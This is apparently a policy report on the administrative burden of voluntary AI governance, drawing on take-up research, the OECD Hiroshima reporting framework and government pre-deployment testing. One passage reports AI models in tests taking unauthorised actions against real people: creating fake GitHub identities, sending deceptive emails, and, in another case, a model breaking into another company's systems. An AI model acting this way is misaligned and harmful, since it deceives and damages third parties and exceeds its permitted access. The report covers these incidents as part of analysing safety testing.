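The benefit does not appear in the inequality, because the person expects to receive it either way. This may be why a larger tax credit did little to raise claims. A message about the task's value changes neither *C* nor *d*, but having someone else do two of the three hours of work brings *C* below the threshold. A deadline can also help, because it gives the person something to lose by waiting.

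### Reminders that did nothing

Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022) tested light reminders on about a million people in six experiments, varying the wording, design, sender and medium (*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*). None of the messages made people more likely to file a tax return or claim the Earned Income Tax Credit.

Bhargava and Manoli got large effects from small changes to a letter about the same credit. The results differ because their subjects had less left to do. They had already filed their tax returns and needed only to sign a worksheet, whereas the people texted in the later experiments had not filed and still had to complete a whole return. A good reminder seems to help when the remaining task is short and to achieve almost nothing when it is long.

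Some messages made people less likely to claim. Bhargava and Manoli tested a notice saying that four out of five people usually claim their refund. According to Daigneault and colleagues, the notice lowered the share who claimed from 23 to 18.8 per cent. Applications or take-up fell significantly in six of the 28 tests that changed only the presentation.

Published studies also make small interventions look more effective than they are. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) gathered 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science for governments. The trials covered 23 million people and included those that failed. On average, a nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, versus 8.7 points in comparable trials from academic journals.

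DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals had printed the trials that happened to produce striking results, so the published estimates were too high. Most of the rest came from differences in what the trials tested. People often cite the gap as proof that effects shrink when governments apply an idea at scale, but reaching more people did not in itself weaken the nudges.

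Daigneault and colleagues saw signs of the same bias among the benefit experiments. Sixteen of the 20 studies that measured take-up found an increase, but 13 of the 25 that measured applications found no significant effect. *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of such nudges as "often mixed", which seems fair. For AI commitments, a reminder email or a redesigned web page would probably produce a gain of one or two percentage points rather than nine.

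Even intensive help can leave participation low. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, studied a programme in Michigan that insulated the homes of low-income households for free. Without encouragement, fewer than 1 per cent of eligible households took part. When the researchers paid for home visits, phone calls and help with applications, participation rose to about 6 per cent, at a cost of more than $1,000 for each additional household.

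Only one household in twenty accepted a free home insulation service worth thousands of dollars, even after someone had come to the door to offer it. Fowlie and her colleagues took this as a sign that the process was a large non-financial burden. After applying, a household still had to let in an inspector and then builders. Some people probably also doubted the offer, and the researchers later found that the insulation saved much less energy than engineers had predicted. The low take-up may therefore have reflected a smaller benefit as well as a larger burden, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

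The home energy programme is relevant to companies because its main obstacle was a sequence of appointments, paperwork and disruption that continued after the household had agreed to take part, rather than the price or a single form. *The Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2004), a review by the economist Janet Currie, concluded that removing individual barriers does not necessarily have much effect, so someone has to deal with all of them together.

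### Companies that leave money unclaimed

Herd and Moynihan (2025) conclude in their survey of the research, *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, that burdens weigh most on people with the fewest resources. A large company should be at the other extreme, because it can pay people to fill in forms and is not at risk of missing deadlines through illness or lack of money.

Few researchers have tested how companies respond to reductions in small burdens. What Works Growth's *Toolkit*, a British guide for officials working on local economic policy, looked for evaluations of ways to raise take-up of voluntary schemes. It found seven, all from the United States and about policies for low-income households.

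One result suggests that personal contact also matters for small organisations. The US government offered grants to child care providers, some of which had never received such funding. Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing administrative burden in pandemic relief and economic recovery programs* reports that outreach with phone calls raised the share of these newcomers who received a grant by 12.4 percentage points. This was five times the effect of texts and emails alone, which implies about 2.5 points for the messages. The office suggests that the calls corrected misconceptions about the grant or the application. However, a child care centre may have only a few employees, so its owner faces the paperwork much as a private person does.

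Larger sums are at stake in corporate taxation. Under the rules at the time, an American company that made a loss could deduct it from earlier years' profits and get back some of the tax it had paid. If it instead kept the loss to reduce future taxes, it had to wait for the money and might never get it if profits did not return. In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, Zwick (2021) examined 1.2 million observations from corporate tax returns and found that only 37 per cent of eligible firms claimed the refund.

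Some firms had good reasons to wait, since claiming took work and a company that expected to pay a higher tax rate later might save more by keeping the loss until then. But Zwick calculated that a simple cost-benefit comparison could not explain such a low claim rate. He then looked at the companies' tax preparers. Firms with better preparers might also be better run, so he studied companies whose preparer had changed, including some whose old preparer had died or moved away. A preparer's death is unlikely to be related to how well the client is run. Small firms that got a more sophisticated preparer became more likely to claim.

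This finding on tax refunds is the closest evidence that small frictions affect companies as well as people. Firms had a clear financial reason to claim the refund, but whether they got it depended partly on who handled their paperwork. The result is strongest for small firms, which often rely on one outside adviser. A corporation with its own tax department has less to gain from a change of accountant.

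Advisers also account for some of the take-up among individuals. In *How administrative burdens undermine public programs*, an interview by Grossmann (2023), Donald Moynihan said that far fewer people would claim the earned income tax credit without tax preparers like H&R Block. His co-author Pamela Herd agreed that the arguments about burdens also apply to businesses, and added that businesses have more political leverage to get their burdens reduced.

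Big companies pay high procedural costs in some voluntary programmes. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began Project XL, which offered companies more flexible rules at a particular site in return for better environmental results than the law required. Each company had to negotiate its own agreement with the agency and local interest groups. A survey of participants in eleven projects found that putting an agreement in place cost more than $450,000 per firm on average (Blackman and Mazurek, 2001, *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations*).

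Blackman and Mazurek found that most of the cost of proposing an experiment under the EPA programme came from dealings between the company and the agency, not from talks with local groups, which most people had blamed. The companies thought poor management at the EPA had inflated this cost. Broader or more complex proposals cost more, so ambitious experiments were the most expensive to propose, even though the programme was meant to encourage them.

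The survey measured what participation cost, but not how many companies stayed away because of the cost, since it covered only companies that had paid it. Those companies may also have exaggerated their expenses to persuade the agency to simplify its procedures. Blackman and Mazurek inferred that the cost favoured large firms, much as transaction costs do in the European Union's carbon market.

A small firm could deal with a complicated tax refund rule by hiring a better accountant, but that would not have made the EPA decide faster in Project XL. When the government causes most of the delay, a company's wealth does little to protect it, except by letting it wait.

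### What carries over to an AI company

The largest AI developers have thousands of employees and their own lawyers. An agreement that cost $450,000 to negotiate would be a minor expense for them, and they don't overlook an invitation because it comes in a plain envelope. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the percentages in the benefit experiments about how much these developers' uptake would rise if a form were shorter. Smaller developers are more like the companies Zwick studied, since a start-up without a policy team may depend on one outside lawyer who has never seen an incident-reporting scheme.

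Expert advisers also have different aims in the two settings. A tax preparer finds money for the client and earns a reputation by finding more, while a company lawyer reviewing a safety disclosure mainly looks for ways it could do harm later. More expertise raised uptake among the firms Zwick studied because preparers used it to claim money. At an AI company, more legal expertise could just as easily add a round of objections. It would probably help only if the company had told its lawyers to find a way to disclose.

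A large developer may be short of specialists' time in the weeks before a release. Few people know a new model well enough to explain its behaviour to an outside tester, and they are also busy preparing it for launch. Hiring would not help quickly, because the specialists would have to spend time teaching new staff about the model.

The closed Social Security offices show how a shortage of this kind can turn a small request into a large cost. The forms stayed the same, but the queues grew. A standard formula from queueing theory describes the process for one reviewer, when both the arrival of requests and the time each one takes vary at random:

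**T = 1 / (μ − λ)**

*T* is the average time from a request to its answer, *μ* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in a week, and *λ* is the number that arrive. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer can handle ten requests a week. If five arrive each week, the average time to an answer is one working day. If eight and a half arrive, it is a little over three days. If a new commitment then adds one more request a week, the average rises to ten working days. The added request needs only half a day of the lawyer's time, but it makes the average time to an answer about three times as long.

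A manager who sees that pattern might reasonably consider a half-day task a serious burden, especially if a launch depends on one of the delayed requests. This suggests that, at a large company, small frictions should matter most close to a release and for work that only a few people can do. They should affect pre-deployment testing more than the four-hour Hiroshima questionnaire, which a company can complete in a quiet month.

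But queues inside a company also reflect its priorities. Congestion is a real constraint on the people in the queue, but a chief executive who cared about a safety report could move it to the front or take the lawyer off something else. Herd's remark about leverage supports this point. The biggest developers negotiate directly with governments over how testing will work, so if a burdensome procedure survives for years, it may be because nobody senior at the company has thought it worth the effort to get it changed.

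Repetition should also reduce the burden. Moynihan told Grossmann that new burdens are especially hard on people because they have built their expectations around the old routine. In his example, Wisconsin asked people on public health insurance to get a letter from their employer saying whether they could get insurance through work. About 17 per cent lost their coverage. The state had meant no harm, but the request depended on employers, who had no reason to hurry. A developer's first outside test is similar, since the safety team must get answers from lawyers, security staff and engineers who have other duties. By the fifth test, the company should have a template and know whom to ask.

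Another difference is that people in all the benefits experiments were applying for something that would help them, such as food stamps. An engineer who reports an incident does the work mostly for others, so a few hours of paperwork might deter the engineer more than a pensioner applying for food stamps. A company that discloses its own faults may not benefit from doing so.

Doing a step for someone helps more than explaining it, and of the findings here, this is the most likely to apply to AI companies as well as people. The effect depends less on poverty or ignorance than on the number of points at which a process can stop, and large organisations have many. A testing body could do for a company what the tax preparers did for families by sending its own staff to set up an evaluation, or by filling in a form from the company's published documents and asking only for corrections. Such help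 costs over a hundred times more than a letter: Daigneault and colleagues quote $88 per case for help with college aid forms and $0.69 for a letter about health insurance. That difference determines what a government can afford when it has to reach many thousands of households, but it hardly matters for a few dozen AI developers.

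## Did a shorter form bring in more voluntary transparency reports?

The Hiroshima reporting framework is the closest thing in AI governance to a before-and-after test of simpler paperwork. The OECD opened the questionnaire in February 2025 and replaced it with an easier version in May 2026. The new version drew 35 reports in its first six months, compared with 20 for the old one over the same length of time. However, 16 of the 35 came from organisations that had reported before, and more than half of the newcomers were French, in a year when France led the G7 and hosted the launch. The easier form may have helped, but there is little sign that it did so among the largest AI developers.

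### Thirty-nine questions and no page limit

Version 1 of the OECD's reporting form for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) had 39 questions in seven parts, on subjects from risk assessment and security to the labelling of AI-generated content. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, explains that the OECD prescribed very little beyond the questions, most of which were open-ended. The OECD set no page limit or structure, and an organisation could write about one model or the whole company, in as much detail as it liked.

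The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed ran from 9 to 60 pages, and their length was only loosely related to the size of the organization. Microsoft's report was 60 pages, OpenAI's was 30 and Anthropic's was 10, while Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14.

The dates on the OECD's list of reports show a strong deadline effect. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* gives the deadline as 15 April 2025. Nineteen organisations had reported by 23 April, 14 of them on or after 11 April. Only one more reported over the next five months. Four others did so in October and November, and the Indian technology company Infosys became the 25th on 29 December. No other organisation reported before the OECD changed the form, though some may have been waiting for the new one.

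### What people found hard about it

In the spring of 2025, three Japanese academics interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants, seven Japanese companies and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's report themselves. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports that many could not tell what some questions meant or how much detail to give. Companies that both build and use AI did not know which role to write from. Several interviewees found the questionnaire repetitive, too long and difficult to complete.

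Some companies prepared their reports mainly by rearranging what they had already published, while others had to collect new information. For several Japanese companies, the hard part was explaining the exercise to other departments and coordinating their answers.

*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes how KDDI, a Japanese telecoms operator, prepared its report. KDDI gave the questions to a generative AI model, which produced first drafts from public sources within seconds, but staff still had to check the drafts, consult colleagues and obtain executive approval. The OECD's estimate of three to four hours may be realistic for a report like KDDI's. It is hard to believe for Microsoft's 60-page report, which legal, technical and policy staff drafted and reviewed repeatedly.

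All 11 companies had finished the form, so the obstacles they complained about did not stop them. Bogen and colleagues gathered views more widely through interviews and a survey that drew 110 responses. They recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the survey percentages don't represent AI companies. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail.

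People told Bogen and colleagues that the form's flexibility could put companies off starting, because each one had to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. Small firms had the fewest staff to spare for this. Some also lacked the information they needed, because a firm that builds a product on another company's model may know little about the data behind that model. Certain specialised firms thought the framework was meant only for makers of large models, which is a learning cost that a simpler set of answers would not remove.

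The OECD had heard similar complaints before the form opened. The UK government says twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft in the summer of 2024. They asked for clearer instructions and fewer repetitive questions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The OECD planned to streamline the text before the launch, but the Tokyo interviewees still complained about overlap the following spring.

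### The organisations that helped design the form

Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that informed the form's design submitted a report under version 1. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI submitted reports, while Meta, Mistral and the American software company Databricks were among those that did not.

Confusing questions do not easily explain this. Meta and Mistral had an unusually good chance to learn what the questions meant and to object to them. Their competitors managed to answer, and Anthropic did so in ten pages. Not every absence is significant, because the 17 also included organisations with few advanced AI systems of their own to report on, such as LNE, a French testing laboratory, and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management.

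Friction could still have played some part. The employee who sat on the task force understood the form, but the company's lawyers may never have seen it, and their approval would have taken as long as at any other firm. However, Meta and Mistral have lawyers and policy staff, and they had more than a year. They seem more likely to have skipped the report because they expected little benefit from it.

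### What changed in May 2026

The OECD (2026) launched version 2 of the form on 28 May in Paris, at an industry event alongside a meeting of G7 ministers. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that only deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Microsoft had asked for something similar in the Tokyo handbook. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026).

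It is less clear that the form is shorter. It still has seven parts, and the launch announcement promised a "simpler, more structured" experience but did not promise fewer questions. The instructions page of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still gave a time estimate of three to four hours, although the OECD may have carried over the old text.

Organisations certainly still had to approve their reports internally. Under the terms printed above the OECD's list, an organisation that submits a report confirms that it has obtained all the necessary internal authorisations and accepts responsibility for anything it discloses, even inadvertently. A cautious lawyer will want to read the answers before anyone agrees to that, whether they are ticks or paragraphs. Version 2 therefore reduced the work of composing answers, which KDDI had already cut to seconds, more than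 the work of approving them.

### Who has reported since

*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for prospective participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 57 organisations that had declared by the launch that they would take part. By 30 November, 35 organisations had reported, including 14 that had not been on the OECD's list of pledges.

The frontier developers among the 35 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian company Cohere and almost certainly Google. One American entry has no name but appears to be Google's, and the figures below assume that it is. Amazon reported under version 1 but has not yet reported again. Mistral pledged a report but has not submitted one. Meta and xAI have not reported under either version.

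| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the first six months | 20 | 35 |
| From organisations new to the framework | 20 | 19 |
| From organisations that had reported before | 0 | 16 |
| From French organisations | 0 | 10 |
| From OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Cohere | 4 | 5 |

The two versions brought in almost the same number of newcomers in their first six months. That is a respectable result for version 2, since the keenest organisations had presumably joined already and only five had joined in the ten months before it launched. The 16 repeat reports are weaker evidence. The OECD expects an update every year and may remove an organisation that goes longer without one, so many of these reports were due regardless of the form. Nine of the 25 original participants have not renewed, and all nine last reported more than a year ago.

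Participation among frontier developers has hardly changed. Version 1 had five after Amazon joined late, and version 2 also has five, with Cohere in Amazon's place.

### Pledges and reports

Companies that pledged to use version 1 did report. Digital Policy Alert lists 13 that had committed by the launch in February 2025. Twelve reported within eleven weeks, and Amazon followed at the end of October. For version 2, the OECD lists 56 organisations, and only 21 of them had reported after six months.

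Much of the shortfall comes from organisations that had never reported before. Among those that pledged, 11 of the 16 that had reported under version 1 (69 per cent) have kept the pledge, compared with 10 of the 40 that had never reported (25 per cent).

Two explanations fit these figures. A first report takes more work than a second, and many of the new pledgers may have few people to write one. Signing up at a G7 event also brings a little free publicity, and some organisations may have wanted only that. The final count will be higher, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and now gives 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its next analysis.

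Looking only at the 13 companies that made the first pledges keeps the participants the same. Twelve of them reported in the first six months of version 1, and ten in the first six months of version 2. Amazon, Preferred Networks and SoftBank did not report in the second period, although all three had pledged again. A second report attracts less attention than a first, and Amazon's previous one was not a year old until the end of October. Even so, these companies already knew the questions and had an easier way to answer them, but their response rate did not improve.

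### An easier form or a bigger campaign?

The OECD changed several things at once. Besides simplifying the answers, it extended the framework "beyond large model developers", in the words of the OECD (2026) press release, to the wider group of organisations that build on AI models or use them. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has reported under version 2 and would have had less reason to think a form for developers of advanced AI applied to it. Thousands of organisations now qualify and 35 have reported, so the number of reports can rise even if a smaller share of eligible organisations submits one.

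Promotion also increased, and the newcomers' nationalities suggest that it mattered. Ten of the 19 are French and three are Canadian. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and Canada held it in 2025, when the Canadian government recommended the framework in a toolkit for small firms that use AI. The other six come from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Luxembourg. None come from Germany, Italy or Britain, although the form was just as easy there. With so few organisations, a couple of enthusiastic officials could have produced this pattern, but that would also be an effect of persuasion rather than of the shorter form.

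Japan is a useful contrast because its organisations had the most help with the form. The Tokyo academics published a worksheet with example answers in November 2025, and the Japanese ministry issued its own question-by-question guide in June 2026. Only two new Japanese organisations have reported since, and the total from Japan has fallen from nine to eight. Most of the willing companies may have joined in 2025, so this doesn't prove the guides were useless. But the result is consistent with the benefit experiments, in which explaining a form achieved less than filling in part of it for people.

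The OECD could easily have run a cleaner test by randomly offering half of the organisations it invited the old form and the other half the new one, with the same event and letter for both. It would then have known how many extra reports the tick boxes brought in. As things stand, the easier form could account for anywhere from none to all of the 19 newcomers, though the French figures make a number toward the lower end more plausible.

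### Do easier answers say less?

Ticking a box takes less effort than writing a paragraph and could give the reader less information, though the paragraphs in version 1 were often uninformative. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most also did not separate current practices from plans. About a third of the reports linked extensively to outside documents, and some companies gave links instead of an answer.

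Bogen and colleagues blamed the wording for part of this. Many questions asked "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer truthfully without describing anything. The researchers also noticed that the companies with the most staff to write detailed answers sometimes gave less detail than others. In those cases, the companies preferred to point to documents they had already polished, so a shortage of staff was clearly not the reason.

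Tick boxes at least let readers count the answers. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) examines the first 31 reports under version 2 for information on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. If the answers had been free text, readers would have struggled to tell whether the six that reported no specific practices had none or had just not mentioned them.

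The numbers are still self-reported. According to the rules on its pilot page, the OECD checks that a report is complete and that its links work, but does not verify the substance. The 16 organisations that have used both forms offer the best chance to see whether answers became less detailed.

### What companies gained, and why some fear a ranking

Many of the Tokyo interviewees valued the effect on their own organisation. To answer the questions, departments had to talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, the online retailer Rakuten credits the process with giving its staff a shared vocabulary for AI governance. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, gained clear material for explaining its safeguards to clients. SoftBank reports better ethics training and more precise rules for using generative AI. These testimonials come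 from a book meant to encourage others to take part, so they probably show the process at its best.

Several Japanese companies found coordination between departments the hardest part of reporting, but many participants also saw the benefit there. If a form were easy enough for one person to complete alone in an afternoon, more companies might report, but fewer would learn anything from it. A benefit that people discover only after doing the work also does little to persuade companies that haven't started.

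The external benefit depends on people being able to tell a good report from a poor one. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented scoring criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The academics came to agree that simple rankings could undermine the incentive to take part. They also feared that companies would focus on their scores at the expense of openness, and proposed giving companies credit for the effort of reporting.

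The objection deserves slightly less weight because it came from organisations that would have been ranked. Bogen and colleagues also saw the opposite danger. If outsiders cannot compare reports, a company with strong practices gains little reputation from publishing one, while a company with weak practices has reason to keep comparison difficult. Tick boxes make companies easier to rank. A company that expects to rank badly could then choose not to report, or it could overstate its practices, since nobody at the OECD will check its answers.

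## What does pre-deployment testing cost a developer each time?

Pre-deployment testing takes much more work than filling in a questionnaire. Testers need the model itself, often with its safeguards weakened, when the developer is busiest preparing a launch. Public accounts describe the steps of a test but seldom say how many hours it takes or how much it costs. The biggest burden appears to be the delay to the release, which far outweighs legal work and forms. During 2026 the leading American developers cooperated more with government testing even though each test was becoming more demanding, so easier procedures are unlikely to be the main reason for the increase.

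### One test from start to finish

The table lists the steps of a test, from the agreement to the published result. The division of costs is partly inferred, because there is more public information about what happens in a test than about who bears the costs.

| Step | Main cost | Who bears it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Negotiation and legal review | Developer and testing body | Once, unless terms change |
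| Scope | Settling whether the model qualifies and which risks to test | Developer and testing body | Each model |
| Secure access | Protected computers, access logs, limits on staff | Developer and testing body | Each model |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Engineers' time and the risk of an accident | Developer, testing body, sometimes outsiders | Each model |
| Support for testers | Time of the few people who know the model | Developer | Each model |
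| Time window | A later release | Developer and its customers | Each model |
| Comments on findings | Technical and legal reading | Developer and testing body | Each model |
| Publication | Damage to reputation if results are bad | Developer | Each published result |

The agreement is the only part of testing that a developer mostly has to negotiate just once. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic had to renegotiate their August 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, describes them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, which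 should prevent some later renegotiation.

Developers have to work out whether each new model is in scope. Since August 2026 they have had a second American route to testing, a voluntary White House framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The framework is based on Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark, and a developer may ask whether its model qualifies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. The state of the art also changes with each release, so a developer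 can't rely on the answer it got for its previous model.

The order makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Axios reported that the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that already uses its unreleased model for coding or research would lose part of that use for up to 30 days, which could easily cost more than the legal review.

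Versions with reduced safeguards, which NIST says developers frequently supply, let evaluators see what a model can do, but such tests can go wrong. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, gave two models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety filters. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. In a separate case, an outside evaluator mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems.

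These tests therefore also burdened people who had no part in them. The British institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring, which will probably make each test slower to set up. But these measures are not administrative friction, because containing a dangerous model is part of testing it safely.

Supporting the testers takes time from staff whom a developer cannot quickly replace. Under the CAISI agreements, evaluators from across government may join a test, and a task force of specialists from several agencies regularly gives feedback. This brings in expertise that CAISI may lack, but it could also mean that the same few engineers answer similar questions from several agencies in the week before a launch.

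After the test, the developer has to read the findings, correct any mistakes and decide what to fix. How much of this becomes public varies. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the White House finalised its framework, an official did not immediately say how the government would report results or which metrics it would use. The British institute does publish some evaluations. In April it reported that a preview of Mythos was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A developer that fears such publicity has a reason to avoid testing, and simplifying the procedure would not remove that reason.

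### The cost of an agreement and the cost of delay

The average cost of a test can be written as

**cost per test = F/n + c + vD**

where *F* is the cost of the agreement, *n* is the number of tests under it, *c* is the staff and security cost of each test, *D* is the number of days by which testing delays the release, and *v* is what a day's delay costs the company. The delay depends on when the developer hands over the model:

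**D = R − S, or zero if S is larger than R**

Here *R* is the length of the review and *S* is the time the developer would have needed before release anyway. If testing runs alongside other preparations and finishes before they do, it does not delay the release.

Suppose an agreement costs $450,000, the average in the EPA's Project XL, and covers five tests, or $90,000 per test. The other numbers in this example are invented. Each test also costs $150,000 in staff and security, and each day of delay costs $1 million. If the review takes 30 days and the model needs only 10 more days of preparation before release, the release slips by 20 days and the test costs about $20.2 million, nearly all of it from delay. Handing over the model ten days earlier would save $10 million, while halving the agreement, staff and security costs would save $120,000.

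Without any delay, the same test would cost $240,000, and halving the legal, staff and security costs would halve that total. Small frictions therefore matter to a large developer mainly when they lengthen the review. For example, a security clearance form that takes an hour to complete could cost the developer millions if it leads to a two-week wait.

The negotiations over the June order also suggest that companies cared most about time. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. If a developer needed 10 of those days for other preparation anyway, full use of the access period would delay its release by 80 days under the draft, 4 under the industry proposal and 20 under the signed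 order.

The 30 days end when the model is released to "other trusted partners", not to the public. These partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so the wait before a public launch could be longer than a month. In August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results, because it is what customers will use. But the developer then has little other preparation left to do during the review, and if the testers find a serious problem, it must either delay the launch or release the model with the problem unresolved.

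The only visible measure of delay comes from GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch on 26 June, but at the government's request it previewed the model to a small group of partners that day instead. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction therefore delayed the launch by at least 12 days. The framework did not yet exist, so this may be a poor guide to how long a normal review would take.

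A more independent test might take longer still. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it, and proposes putting outside research centres between developers and the deciding agencies. It concedes that this would take more time and resources but considers that manageable, because the centres already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This argument addresses the burden on the government better than the burden on the developer, since the centres' resources don't make the developer's engineers available any sooner.

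### How often, how early and how deeply

The number of leading American developers with CAISI agreements has grown from two to five, so signing is no longer rare among them. The results of these agreements are harder to see.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first two agreements. Some were of models not yet released, but the agreements also cover assessments after release, and NIST does not count the two separately. It also does not report how long the tests took or how many risks each one covered, so a few days of testing for one hazard would count the same as a month of testing for several. The record therefore shows that testing happens regularly, but not whether it happens early enough to change a model.

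The White House framework also exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even though a developer cannot recall one after release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the rules would most likely affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit anything. Ramkumar describes the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation; the high cost of a test does not explain it.

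The government's capacity may also limit the depth of testing. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS. He was criticising a rival administration, but the concern is reasonable. If submissions grow faster than the number of testers, developers will wait longer or get shallower tests.

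### Did separate national procedures keep companies away?

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was an early supporter of the friction account. In the spring of 2024, when three of four developers had reportedly not yet given the British institute access before release, he told Politico that AI companies could not go through separate procedures in every country. He added that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

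The complaint is plausible. Each country's institute may want its own agreement, secure connection and briefing, so a developer that deals with five institutes could have to repeat most of the items in the table five times. But Meta's conduct does not support the idea that duplication held it back. Two years later, it was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements, although according to Clegg the US institute mattered most to it.

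Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, became the US institute's first independent evaluator before the institute was renamed CAISI in 2025. Under the partnership, developers of any size would be able to test a model once and share the results with a global network of safety institutes. The first benchmark, a test of chemistry risks called DualChem, appeared in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Sharing results would avoid some duplicate testing, but an institute with its own methods, such as the British simulated attack, would still need access to the model.

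The most informative case is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released to approved partners on 1 September 2026. Anthropic did not give the British institute access before release, which the Financial Times described as a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access. The institute had tested the Mythos preview only months earlier, so Anthropic already knew the procedure, and a later model in the same series should have been among the easiest to submit.

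Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. The institute had just published its findings about unauthorised actions, most of them by an Anthropic model, and that might have strained relations. But OpenAI also appeared in those findings and still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September.

American policy is a better explanation. Later that month the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access. By 11 October the administration had reportedly reversed its request (The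 Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

In September and October, the US government changed its position on whether American companies should use the mechanism. Nothing suggests that the length of the British forms changed. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, had already warned that restricting foreign institutes' access weakens the evidence needed to deal with a shared crisis.

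The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a less clear case. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Some of those months may have been spent on terms and security arrangements, which would be administrative friction. But the US government had also cut off foreign users in June, so the length of the talks doesn't measure that friction.

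### What changed in June 2026

The June order responded to Mythos, whose hacking abilities Anthropic had announced in April. It required several departments to design a framework within 60 days and stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. In principle, this gave developers an orderly way to get a model reviewed.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control rules to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In effect, the order made both models unavailable to the entire public. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so the department that offered voluntary testing could also remove a product from the market.

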